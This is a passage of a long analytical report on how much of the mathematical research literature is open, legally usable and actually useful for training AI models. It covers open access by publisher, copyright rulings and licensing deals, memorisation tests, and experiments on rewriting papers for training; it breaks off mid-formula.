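The mix of journals behind that last figure has changed. In 2013 most of these articles were in new journals that charged authors a fee, including some that zbMATH Open later dropped. More recent ones are often in subscription journals that make an individual article open access for a fee, which a university or national agreement may cover. Brennan and colleagues found fees of $550 to $4,140 per article, and note that mathematicians have less grant money to pay them than laboratory scientists do. Posting a preprint costs nothing, which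 helps explain why arXiv has done more than publishers to make mathematics free to read.

Publishers generally let authors post the version they first submitted, but many restrict the version revised after peer review. The free version of a paper is therefore often a preprint rather than the final text. Authors can replace a preprint with a corrected one, but some never do, so a corpus of free papers may contain errors that referees caught before publication.

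Access also varies by field. Posting on arXiv is standard in most of pure mathematics and in mathematical physics. It is less common in numerical analysis and most applications of mathematics, so a corpus built from arXiv will underrepresent them. Publications that are free but not on arXiv are unusually common in a few specialised topics, such as fixed point theorems and fuzzy structures, where researchers tend to publish many papers. A high share of open papers doesn't necessarily mean a field's best work is open.

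Older work is much less likely to be free to read. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the publications had a free version, according to the same records. The years from 2021 to 2024, at about 120,000 publications a year, account for some 480,000 items, only a tenth of the index. Papers from before 1991 predate arXiv, and few of their authors have posted them there since. Unless a publisher or digital library opens the older papers, they can stay closed for decades, because copyright typically lasts until 70 years after the author's death.

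This matters more in mathematics than in most sciences because proofs do not go out of date. Textbooks and survey articles re-explain the best-known old results, but Brennan and colleagues argue that such writing takes too much work to cover more than a fraction of the research literature. A model trained on recent open papers would learn many old theorems from citations and restatements but often miss the original proofs.

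### Publishers and delayed access

A few companies control much of what remains closed. Brennan and colleagues counted 117,702 journal papers from 2020 in zbMATH Open and found that Springer and Elsevier had published just over 40% of them. Those two, together with Taylor & Francis, Wiley and World Scientific, published more than half, and the 25 largest publishers accounted for 72%. The table shows the two largest publishers and four smaller ones with notable access policies.

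| Publisher | Share of 2020 papers | Free access |
|---|---|---|
| Springer | 21.22% | Back issues of some journals, through the French digital library Numdam |
| Elsevier | 19.13% | Mathematics journals, four years after publication |
| American Mathematical Society | 1.09% | Journals, five years after publication |
| EMS Press | 0.62% | 22 journals open on publication in 2026 |
| Mathematical Sciences Publishers | 0.55% | Five journals open on publication in 2026 |
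| EDP Sciences | 0.38% | Six journals open on publication in 2026 |

Under delayed access, a publisher sells subscriptions to recent issues and makes each article free after a fixed period. An Elsevier mathematics paper from early 2022 would have become free in early 2026. Elsevier can afford this partly because there is little market for old papers in other fields, so it would lose little revenue if those fields expected the same access. The American Mathematical Society, a non-profit, has nearly the same policy.

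The open-access shares from zbMATH Open may not include all of Elsevier's older mathematics papers that are free to read. The share of papers free only from publishers peaked at 18%, and most of those were in fee-charging journals. The peak would probably have been higher if the index had counted all of Elsevier's older papers as free. If many are missing, more of the older literature is free to read than the shares suggest, perhaps by 10 or 15 percentage points, though Elsevier's terms for these papers are less permissive than a standard open licence.

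In August 2024 the International Mathematical Union (IMU) endorsed the recommendation of Brennan and colleagues that every mathematics journal make its articles free within five years of publication. The recommendation covers all past articles that exist as digital files or scans, and it gives 1 January 2026 as a reasonable date. To comply, a publisher must offer the final published version for download without payment or registration. The IMU prefers a licence that also lets others redistribute the papers. It has no power over publishers, and one of its committees made a similar recommendation in 2002.

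Brennan and colleagues chose five years because Elsevier and the American Mathematical Society had used similar periods for about a decade without harming their subscriptions. The other publishers they interviewed ranged from open to completely uninterested, and the uninterested ones usually saw no business reason to open old issues. Brennan and colleagues expected some publishers to comply at once but thought it unlikely that all would agree in the foreseeable future.

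It is hard to tell how many publishers have complied. As of August 2026, the IMU's *Ad hoc Committee on Permissions* page recorded the endorsement but no responses from publishers. No public list of compliant journals has come to light, nor has any announcement by Springer of a general five-year limit. Springer's decision matters most because Springer publishes more mathematics than any other company, and Elsevier already meets the limit for its mathematics journals.

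The clearest progress has come from small publishers that use a model called Subscribe to Open. If enough libraries renew their subscriptions, the publisher makes that year's articles free to everyone without charging authors. Simonite's *EMS Press announces third year of full open access* (2026) reports that EMS Press, the European Mathematical Society's publishing house, met its targets for all 22 of its journals in the scheme. MSP's *Subscribe to Open* page lists five open journals for 2026, including *Geometry & Topology* and the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Some journals have also changed publishers, and Research Information's *Mathematics journals leave commercial publisher for community model* describes a move to EMS Press in spring 2026.

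The model can easily fail because it depends on yearly renewals. According to EDP Sciences' *Open Access Status Update for Mathematics Journals in 2026 (June)* (2026), only four of its six journals with SMAI had secured enough support by the end of June. All six opened for the year only after the French research agency CNRS added support. EMS Press, Mathematical Sciences Publishers and EDP Sciences together published about 1.5% of the 2020 papers, so their success barely changes the overall total. Their commitments for 2026 concern new articles, whereas the IMU's recommendation is mainly about back issues.

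### Books, scans and other languages

The IMU's recommendation excludes books. Publishers rely on steady sales of popular titles over many years, and authors usually receive royalties, though these are small for most mathematicians. Ju and colleagues listed 3,300 textbooks from five major publishers but could collect only 1,900. If books do contain close to 48 billion tokens, the gap is large, and it affects the part of the literature that explains mathematics most fully.

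Older work is also harder to use for training because much of it exists only on paper or as page images, and a training corpus needs text. Ju and colleagues had to run text recognition on every paper and textbook in their collection.

*Digitisation of scanned reviews from zbMATH Open*, by Gipp, Pluzhnikov and colleagues, describes a recent project to convert 254,444 scanned pages from the index's older volumes. The pages hold 823,280 entries, which are short reviews of publications, not the publications themselves. The commercial program Mathpix converted 99.1% of the pages into LaTeX, and three small language models then identified where each review began and ended. The project cost less than 4% as much as traditional methods would have.

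The team matched 662,720 reviews to the right publications, about 89% of the total, and made them public in March 2026. In testing, they had to discard roughly a tenth of the output because the language models had hallucinated text. In some volumes, the program could hardly distinguish the digit 1 from the letters l and i. Confusing them is harmless in most prose, but it could turn the sum 1 + 3 + 5 into an expression with a variable. Editors had approved only 31,152 of the reviews by the time Gipp and colleagues wrote.

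Scanning the papers themselves would be a much larger job. The reviews fill about a quarter of a million pages, while 4.9 million publications of 20 pages each would fill 98 million. Many of the publications, especially recent ones, are already digital. For the rest, the low cost of the zbMATH project suggests that permission and access to the printed volumes may be bigger obstacles than conversion.

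Language is another barrier. Much of the older literature is in German, French and Russian, but the effect is hard to measure because none of these counts separates publications by language. Corpus builders can lose such work even when it is free and digital. MegaMath's filter, for example, keeps only English text.

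## Which publications may legally be used for training

Whether a paper may legally be copied into a training corpus depends on how the developer got the text, what licence it carries and which country's law applies. Free access to a paper does not include permission to copy it, though the law sometimes allows developers to copy paywalled papers.

A paper may be free to read with all other rights reserved, or it may carry an open licence, which lets anyone copy it on stated conditions. Its publisher may have licensed it to an AI company, which can then train on it even if the public cannot read it. A developer with no licence or subscription may find it only in an unauthorised copy, typically in a pirate library. Several of these can be true of the same article, which might be available both as a preprint on arXiv and as a pirated PDF of the published version.

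### arXiv and open licences

Most mathematics papers on arXiv are free to read, but their licence does not permit others to copy or adapt the text. This is arXiv's default licence, which gives arXiv a permanent, non-exclusive right to distribute the paper and leaves the copyright with the author. Older papers generally have only this licence, though recent ones more often carry a Creative Commons licence.

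Of the standard open licences from Creative Commons, CC BY is the most common in academic publishing. It lets anyone copy and adapt a work for any purpose, including commercial use, as long as they credit the author. Some others forbid commercial use or adapted copies. Stephanie Decker, a professor at Birmingham Business School who works on open access policy, accepts that open licences allow machine learning but notes that they were designed for human readers. A model trained on thousands of CC BY papers usually credits none of them when it answers a question, and it is unclear whether that breaks the licence.

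About 245,000 publications in zbMATH Open, or 5% of its entries, have a known open licence. If they are as long as the average arXiv paper, they contain about 4 billion tokens. The true figure may be higher, since the licences of some entries are unknown. But a developer who used only openly licensed papers would have little research mathematics to train on, so most developers rely on copyright exceptions that allow copying without permission.

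### Fair use in American courts

In the United States, the main exception to copyright is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. A "transformative" purpose, one that adds something new instead of replacing the original, favours the user. Copyright protects an author's wording, not the ideas or facts, so anyone may state and prove that the first n odd numbers sum to n². Training still raises a legal difficulty because a developer normally copies the whole document, including its wording.

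In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in San Francisco that training on their books was fair use, and that Anthropic could also scan print books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the millions of pirated copies in the company's central library. A developer could therefore be liable for how it acquired a book even if training on the book was lawful.

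Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated copies. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's finding on training. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that people outside the class remain free to sue and that some already have.

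Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta won on fair use only because the authors had produced too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing works. That argument is probably stronger for textbooks, which an AI tutor might replace, than for research papers, whose authors earn nothing from sales. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, each decision rested on the facts of its own case.

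The first appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a judgment for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a competing legal search engine on thousands of Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The engine found existing court opinions and was not generative AI (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026).

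The ruling's reach is disputed. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court as finding that a market for licensing headnotes as training text was developing rapidly, which counted against Ross. The case does not support a rule as broad as the article's headline, because Ross was competing directly with the company it copied from. The court also called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, still sees a threat to generative AI companies, as the title of its article states, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).

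Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. For example, the odd-number theorem can be stated naturally in only a few ways, so the bare statement should have little or no protection, while a page explaining it would have much more. If courts apply merger narrowly, collections of short mathematical statements could carry more legal risk than they seem to.

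None of these cases was about journal articles. The closest precedent may be *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). The federal appeals court in New York held that Texaco's photocopying of journal articles for its scientists was not fair use, partly because publishers offered licences. In 2015 the same court allowed Google to scan millions of books for its search service. Judges in New York will have to reconcile the two decisions in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the trial judge in October that licensing markets for AI training already exist, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. In November the technology industry association CCIA took the opposite side in *AI and Copyrights* (2026), which called the litigation the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

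In another New York case, Elsevier, four other publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in May 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), their main claim is that Meta downloaded millions of books and journal articles from pirate sites to train Llama. Meta replied that courts have rightly found that such training can be fair use (quoted in Emirates 24/7, *Major publishers sue Meta over copyright infringement in AI training*). Since Elsevier is the second-largest publisher of mathematics papers, a ruling could affect a large part of the literature.

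### The European exceptions

The European Union relies on written exceptions instead. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) describes the two exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive that cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Publishers cannot opt out or remove this right by contract. Article 4 applies to everyone, including companies, but rights holders can opt out by reserving the right to mine their works. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable.

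Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content, wherever they did the training. For models that were already on the market, they have until August 2027 to publish the summary. They may describe private datasets in general terms, so a mathematician may be unable to tell from the summary whether a particular paper was used.

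For a commercial developer, the position in late 2026 is roughly as follows.

| Condition of the paper | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Free to read, no open licence | Depends on fair use | Allowed under Article 4 unless the rights holder has opted out |
| Openly licensed | Allowed within the licence terms; fair use may allow more | Allowed within the licence terms; Article 4 may allow more |
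| Licensed to the developer | Allowed within the contract | Allowed within the contract |
| Available only as an unauthorised copy | High legal risk, and district courts have differed | Outside both exceptions, which require lawful access |

The European rules are less settled than they appear in the table. The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers disagree about how far "text and data mining" covers training a generative model. There is also no single agreed format for an opt-out, and the European Commission was still consulting on formats in January 2026. An opt-out notice on a publisher's website may not reach a crawler that finds the author's preprint elsewhere. Opting out after a model has been trained does not remove what the model learned.

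### What publishers sell and what they forbid

Licensing avoids most of this uncertainty, and some academic publishers have found it profitable. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced in 2024 that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million for access to its content. Wiley reported $23 million from one deal in its 2024 financial year. Rachael Samberg of the University of California, Berkeley, library and Hansen of Authors Alliance write that the two publishers did not first ask authors for permission. They suspect this was legal, because most academic authors sign over extensive rights when they publish.

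Authors receive much smaller amounts. *Intellectual Property and Brainpower Versus AI in Academic Publishing*, from the American Association of University Professors, cites estimates of less than $100 per book for deals that Johns Hopkins University Press planned to negotiate. JSTOR, a digital archive of journals, offered the association 60% of the revenue from licensing its magazine. The association declined, partly because individual authors could not opt out. It thought a small publisher negotiating alone might get only a thousandth of a penny per word, or about $390 for the magazine's 39 million archived words.

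These prices give very different totals for mathematics. The literature's 80 billion tokens are at most 60 billion words, which would cost no more than $600,000 at a thousandth of a penny each. Licences for 200,000 mathematics books at $100 each would cost $20 million. At the $3,000 per book in the Anthropic settlement, the same books would cost $600 million, but that settlement compensated for alleged piracy, so it is a poor guide to a normal licence fee. A leading AI company could probably afford to license the mathematical literature, but reaching agreements with hundreds of publishers would be harder.

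A university library's subscription contract can forbid researchers from using articles in ways that copyright law would allow. Samberg and Hansen quote one publisher's proposed clause, which would bar a university from using subscribed articles to train any AI tool that outsiders could use. The clause would also limit researchers using third-party tools to small portions of the text in a closed system, and would forbid them from training those tools.

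The proposed terms would have prevented chemists from sharing a model they trained in 2017 on 12,000 papers about making metal oxides. The model was built to predict the results of different reaction conditions and could not reproduce the papers. In the EU, a publisher could not enforce these terms against a research organisation covered by Article 3, but American universities have to negotiate for the same freedom.

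The American Mathematical Society's *MathSciNet Consortium License Agreement* with the University of California, signed in January 2026, covers a database of reviews and publication records. It preserves fair use and allows some text and data mining, but forbids crawlers and the downloading of substantial portions of the database. Researchers can retrieve records in batches with the society's own tools. The agreement does not cover the full text of journals, so it is little evidence of the terms mathematicians have for the papers themselves.

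### Testing whether closed text has reached models

Court cases provide the most direct evidence that developers have obtained closed text. Alsup found that Anthropic had acquired millions of pirated books, and Meta's downloads were part of the record in *Kadrey*. Obtaining a text does not prove that a developer trained on it, and accounts of the Anthropic case conflict on whether the company did. The Associated Press reports that it used pirated copies to train Claude, while the AAUP maintains that it ultimately did not.

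When the training data are secret, researchers can test a model for signs that it was trained on a particular text. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, did this with 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that O'Reilly founded. They showed a model an original passage and three paraphrases, and asked it to pick the original. A model that was not trained on the passage should be right about a quarter of the time, unless something else reveals the answer.

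To allow for such clues, the team compared books published before the model's training data ended with newer books that it could not have seen. They reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen older book gets a higher recognition score than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUROC of 50% means the test separates the two groups no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 82% on text behind O'Reilly's paywall. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on the free samples than on the paywalled text, and GPT-4o mini scored about 50%.

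The result is decent evidence that GPT-4o was trained on some of the paywalled text, but it does not show how that text got into the training data. It could have come from a pirate library, from copies elsewhere on the web or from users who pasted passages into ChatGPT. Newer books may also differ from older ones in ways that make their original passages harder to identify. GPT-4o mini has the same training cutoff and showed no such effect, which helps to rule this out, although a smaller model might not detect the clues that distinguish an original passage. A score of 50% also does not prove that a book was absent from the training data, since a model can be trained on a text without memorizing its wording.

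The test would be harder to use on mathematics papers. A published article often has nearly the same wording as its free preprint, so a model that recognises the article may have been trained only on the preprint. Theorem statements are also hard to paraphrase without changing their meaning. The test would probably work better on older, paywalled papers with long passages of prose and no arXiv version.

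### Consent, credit and unpublished work

For many mathematicians the issue is consent and credit as much as copyright. In June 2026 a 17-member working group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* reports that the Declaration had 37 verified signatories on its first day, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. The Declaration does not oppose AI in mathematics, but it objects that companies have exploited licences written without AI in mind or infringed copyright, and that their models do not properly cite the work they draw on. It urges mathematical organisations to develop licensing agreements that prevent training on published work without consent.

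This is hard to reconcile with the Union's 2024 advice on open access, which favours licences that let others redistribute papers. More permissive licences of this kind give authors less control over training. A licence could allow redistribution but reserve training rights, although the reservation might have no effect in the United States if courts decide that training is fair use.

A dispute between the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI raises the question of credit for unpublished work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster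 had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

The two sides are partly arguing about different routes by which an idea can reach a company or its model. An idea can reach a company through conversation without entering a training corpus, and it can reach a model through users' prompts if the company trains on them. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a related result that, unlike OpenAI's solution, uses no outside force on the fluid. This shows that they had serious work of their own, but not that OpenAI used it. Dated records of what OpenAI's staff knew, what instructions they gave the agents and what data the model trained on would be much better evidence.

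Mathematicians also called on OpenAI in autumn 2026 to disclose its sources. A full list of training documents would help settle questions about published papers, but would not reveal an idea that someone passed on in conversation. Even if Buckmaster's account is right, copyright would give him limited help because it does not protect a mathematical method. Academic norms are stricter and require credit for an idea whether or not anyone copied the text.

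### The case for unrestricted use

Samberg and Hansen base their case for research use on the difference between facts and wording. A university pays for journals so that its researchers can learn from them, and the researchers may teach or write about what they learned. In their view, forbidding a tool that has learned facts from the same articles gives publishers control over knowledge that copyright leaves free. This argument fits mathematics well, since copyright does not cover theorems, but it is less persuasive when a model reproduces long passages of an author's explanation.

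Several readers who commented on Decker's article defended commercial training. One argued that the public had already paid for much of the research, and that authors who chose an open licence had accepted uses they might dislike. Another warned that if models cannot learn from peer-reviewed work, they will learn from whatever else is online. Decker replied that foreign students' fees pay for much of the research in British business schools, and questioned whether commercial use would benefit the societies that fund open access.

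Requiring permission could also favour the largest companies, which can pay for licences and lawyers, while a university group building an open model often cannot. Kochetkov, who wants authors to have a right to refuse, also worries about domination by a few companies and proposes international transparency rules. Without such rules, developers who publish their training data may face the most objections, because rights holders can search an open corpus such as MegaMath for their papers but cannot search OpenAI's training data.

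## What models learn from research papers, and what papers leave out

A developer who can lawfully use research papers still needs to know whether a model learns anything from them. In the best-known test, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that training on arXiv papers brought no notable improvement on its mathematics benchmarks and sometimes made a model worse.

### Training on papers alone

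Shao and colleagues used two collections. MathPile, which they count at 8.9 billion tokens, consists mostly of arXiv papers. The arXiv section of RedPajama, an open corpus, has 28 billion tokens of LaTeX source. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each collection for 150 billion tokens, or about 17 passes over MathPile and 5 over the RedPajama papers. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which had earlier training on code, on each collection for 40 billion tokens. The table gives some of the larger model's scores.

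| Test | Before | After MathPile | After RedPajama papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29.0 | 23.6 | 28.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 38.1 | 35.8 | 35.2 |
| miniF2F (formal proofs of competition problems) | 21.7 | 16.4 | 11.9 |

Some scores rose. On one set of Chinese exam questions, the model went from 21.1 to about 25, no better than guessing among four options. The smaller model started at 3.0 on MATH and reached only 3.3 or 3.4 after training on papers. It reached 13.6 after training on the same number of tokens, 150 billion, from DeepSeek's web corpus.

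The finding has limits. Shao and colleagues note that they did not test larger models, papers mixed with other data, or tasks such as turning a formal proof into ordinary prose. The benchmarks also stop far below research level, so a model could have learned a lot of algebraic geometry without scoring any higher. Papers may also help more when mixed with other data. The small model scored 8.9 on MATH after training on OpenWebMath, and 11.2 after training on Proof-Pile-2, which adds arXiv papers and mathematical code to the same web pages. But the code or the smaller number of repeats could also explain that gain.

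Developers still train models on papers. The final DeepSeekMath model was trained on 500 billion tokens, 10% of them from arXiv. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes a training mix that includes the same RedPajama papers and newer LaTeX files. These choices show that developers expect some benefit from papers, but neither team measured what the papers contributed to the finished model.

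### The learnability gap

In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on scientific books and papers from many fields. They use the term "learnability gap" for the difference between how much knowledge a text contains and how much a model gains by training on it. They infer the gap from test scores rather than measuring it directly.

To see what scientific text adds, the researchers needed models that had not already trained on it. They assembled 5.37 trillion tokens of web pages, code and mathematical web text, left out books and papers, and trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters from scratch. The main experiments start from copies of these models that had processed 930 billion of those tokens. The models had still seen some science, because ordinary web pages discuss it and the corpus included 493 billion tokens of web mathematics, but they had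 not trained on the research literature itself.

The team prepared the books and papers at three levels:

- **Filtered.** A text-recognition model converted scanned PDFs to text. Simple rules and a small classifier then removed duplicates, badly garbled files, advertisements and anything not in English. This left 601 billion tokens.
- **Cleaned.** GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went through the text in pieces of about 256 tokens. It deleted reference lists, page headers and recognition errors, and repaired broken formulas and tables. The text shrank by about 20%.
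- **Expanded.** Qwen3-235B, a larger open model from Alibaba, rewrote papers in pieces of about 1,000 tokens. Its instructions were to fill in any step marked "clearly" or "it follows that", explain technical terms and add analogies. The average expanded paper had about 20,500 tokens, compared with 8,200 for the papers in the corpus that were only cleaned. The team did not expand the books.

Each model then trained on another 600 billion tokens. One copy kept the original mix, and the other used a mix that was half scientific text, with two parts papers to one part books.

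Filtered text gave a negligible gain over the original mix. Cleaning added 0.38 points to the average score, and expansion added another 0.98. The gain from cleaning is small enough that chance differences between training runs could explain much of it. The gain from expansion is more convincing because a separate comparison of cleaned and expanded versions of the same papers also favoured the expanded ones.

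Compared with the original mix, the fully processed corpus raised average scores by 2.12 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.95 for the larger one. Those averages include two tests the team made itself. On the standard benchmarks alone, the gains were 1.76 and 2.38.

Scores rose much more on the team's own tests, by 5.60 and 8.40 points. Qwen3-32B wrote the multiple-choice questions for these tests from books and papers that the team had kept out of training. Each question has seven options, so guessing would score about 14%. One asks which statement is true of a generalised derivative in optimisation theory, and the answer is that it always exists for functions of a given kind. The table shows how uneven the gains were for the 7-billion-parameter model.

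| Test | Original mix | Half scientific text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's questions from papers | 41.6 | 52.2 | +10.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 38.8 | 45.8 | +7.0 |
| Team's questions from books | 47.4 | 53.6 | +6.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 43.2 | 49.3 | +6.1 |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 48.4 | +2.4 |
| MATH | 20.7 | 20.4 | −0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.7 | 27.3 | −1.4 |

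Most of the large gains are on tests that reward specialist knowledge. Reasoning puzzles are an exception, but the MATH score did not change, even with the expanded papers. The result on competition mathematics therefore matches DeepSeek's. The experiment's evidence for the value of papers is about knowledge of the subjects they cover, and even the gains there may be inflated, because Qwen models wrote both the expanded papers and the team's test questions.

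Qin and colleagues favour the explanation that experts write for other experts and skip steps that a model would need to learn the argument. Two other possible explanations for the learnability gap fit the evidence less well. The tests used by Shao and colleagues may have been too elementary to reveal what models learned from papers, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because filtered text gave almost no gain even on questions drawn from the same kind of literature. Bad text recognition is also a possible cause, but cleaning removed much of the damage and helped only slightly, and DeepSeek's papers came straight from LaTeX files with their formulas intact.

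The best share of scientific text depended on the goal. In trials with shares from 15% to 100%, the average over all benchmarks peaked at 50%, while scores on the team's own questions kept rising with the share. In a matched comparison, a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens gained 0.76 points, compared with 0.98 for the copy that started from 930 billion.

### One step with its reasoning supplied

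An example printed in *Data Darwinism* shows what expansion involves. It comes from a paper on how a cloud of moving particles spreads out. A function M(v) gives the proportion of particles that have each velocity v. If very fast particles are rare, the cloud obeys the ordinary diffusion equation. In one dimension, the rate of spreading is

D = ∫ v² M(v) dv

The paper covers the other case in one sentence, which begins "Clearly the fat tail equilibrium renders the above integral unbounded". A reader who does not find this clear has to work out several steps.

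A fat tail means that very fast particles are much more common than under a bell curve. A simple example is M(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²)). The proportions add up to 1, as they should. To find D, multiply by v² and rewrite the fraction:

v² M(v) = (1/π) × (1 − 1/(1 + v²))

For large v this approaches 1/π instead of falling to zero, so each further stretch of velocities adds about the same amount to the total. Integrating from −R to R gives

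(2/π) × (R − arctan R)

This is about 5.4 for R = 10 and about 636 for R = 1,000. Since arctan R never exceeds π/2, the total grows without limit as R increases. D is therefore infinite, the ordinary diffusion equation does not apply, and the paper has to rescale time differently.

The calculation also shows when the claim is true. If M(v) falls off like 1/vᵃ, then v² M(v) falls off like 1/vᵃ⁻², and the integral is finite only if a is greater than 3. The example has a = 2. With a = 4, fast particles would still be more common than under a bell curve, but D would be finite.

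Qwen's expanded version explains the notation and states that there is too much weight at high velocities for the integral to converge, but it doesn't calculate anything. It also defines a fat tail as one that "decays only algebraically", meaning like a power of v, and says that D then diverges. The case a = 4 shows that this is not true in general. The expanded version is easier to read, but a model trained on it would learn a slightly wrong theorem.

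The second printed example, from particle physics, has a plainer mistake. Text extraction had dropped a particle's name from the original, and Qwen identified the particle as a ρ⁰ meson. The stated mass range, 0.488 to 0.508, fits a neutral kaon, and the ρ⁰ is more than 50% heavier. The original had also lost its units of distance, and Qwen supplied millimetres without any support in the passage. The instructions required complete fidelity to the source. Qin and colleagues do not mention the error, and they praise the example's particle names in their commentary.

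Cleaning has a similar problem. In one badly scanned paper, GPT-OSS-120B turned an illegible theorem into a claim that there is "a unique Markov process satisfying the required condition", but never stated the condition. Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that specialists, or a much stronger model, need to check a corpus of this kind before anyone treats it as a more readable copy of the literature.

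### Clearer text or a better teacher

The gain from expansion could come from clearer text or, as with rewritten web pages, from distillation. Compared with cleaned versions of the same papers, those expanded by GPT-OSS-120B gave a gain of 0.75 points and those expanded by Qwen3-235B gave 1.27. The larger gain from the stronger model suggests distillation, but a stronger model should also be better at explaining what a paper contains, so the result fits both explanations. The follow-up model, daVinci-LLM, doesn't help distinguish them, because Qin and colleagues trained it on the GPT-OSS version for the first 6 trillion tokens and the Qwen version for the last 2 trillion, and changed other parts of the mix too.

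Two controls would separate the effects. In the first, the rewriting model would receive only each paper's title and subject and write an explanation of the same length from its own knowledge. Any advantage of the expanded papers over this text would have to come from the papers. In the second, the rewriting model would be no stronger than the model being trained. It could then add little that the model being trained lacked, so any gain would have to come from spelling out the papers' text.

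In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) came close to the second control, but with mathematical web pages instead of papers. They first had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 5.7 on MATH after training on the raw pages, 19.4 with step-by-step paraphrases and 25.4 with the pages plus the added reasoning. These gains could be the result of distillation from GPT-4o-mini.

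They then let the small model write the reasoning itself, after a small amount of initial supervision. For each passage, the model generated several explanations, chose among them using its own probabilities, and trained on the result. Repeating this process improved the model over at least three rounds, and it clearly beat models trained on raw text alone. Distillation cannot explain the improvement from one round to the next, since no stronger model took part in those rounds. It is uncertain whether the same method would work on research papers, because a small model may be unable to fill in the steps that papers leave out.

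*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a related result from an earlier experiment. A model generated 840 million tokens of paraphrases from 1.3 million tokens of articles, and training on them improved its performance on questions about the articles by 16.6%. A weaker model, with 1 billion parameters, could not produce useful paraphrases, and beyond a certain size, larger models brought no further benefit.

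Studies of ordinary web text also suggest that stronger rewriting models bring only limited gains. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of several sizes turn web pages into word problems with solutions. A new 6.2-billion-parameter model averaged 14.4 after training on the output of a 270-million-parameter rewriter, 16.9 with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter and 16.7 with a 27-billion-parameter one. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 for rewriters with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. If distillation were the main benefit, the largest rewriters should have been well ahead.

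But filling in a research argument is much harder than reformatting a web page. When Niklaus and colleagues used a more demanding prompt that asked the rewriter to plan and reason before writing, a 4-billion-parameter model did better than a 1-billion-parameter one (14.6 against 13.7). The advantage of Qwen3-235B on papers may be an extreme case of the same effect. Making the text explicit probably accounts for a real part of the 0.98 points, but the published experiments don't show how much.

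Explicit reasoning can also help when the training data includes no papers. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes very small models, with 150 million parameters, trained on mixtures of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. Replacing 10% of the web pages with solutions significantly improved the models' predictions, and 20% worked best. Introducing the solutions later in training made the results worse.

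### Reconstructing how a paper was written

Expansion replaces the author's text. Xu and colleagues instead kept the text of their 1.8 million arXiv papers and had a model invent the work around it. The result reads like a long writing session. It begins with a request to write the paper and a plan that outlines every section. Before each section comes a passage of deliberation on what the section should establish, and before the abstract comes a review of the whole. If q is the request, p the plan, cᵢ the deliberation before section sᵢ, and c* the review before abstract a, the training document is

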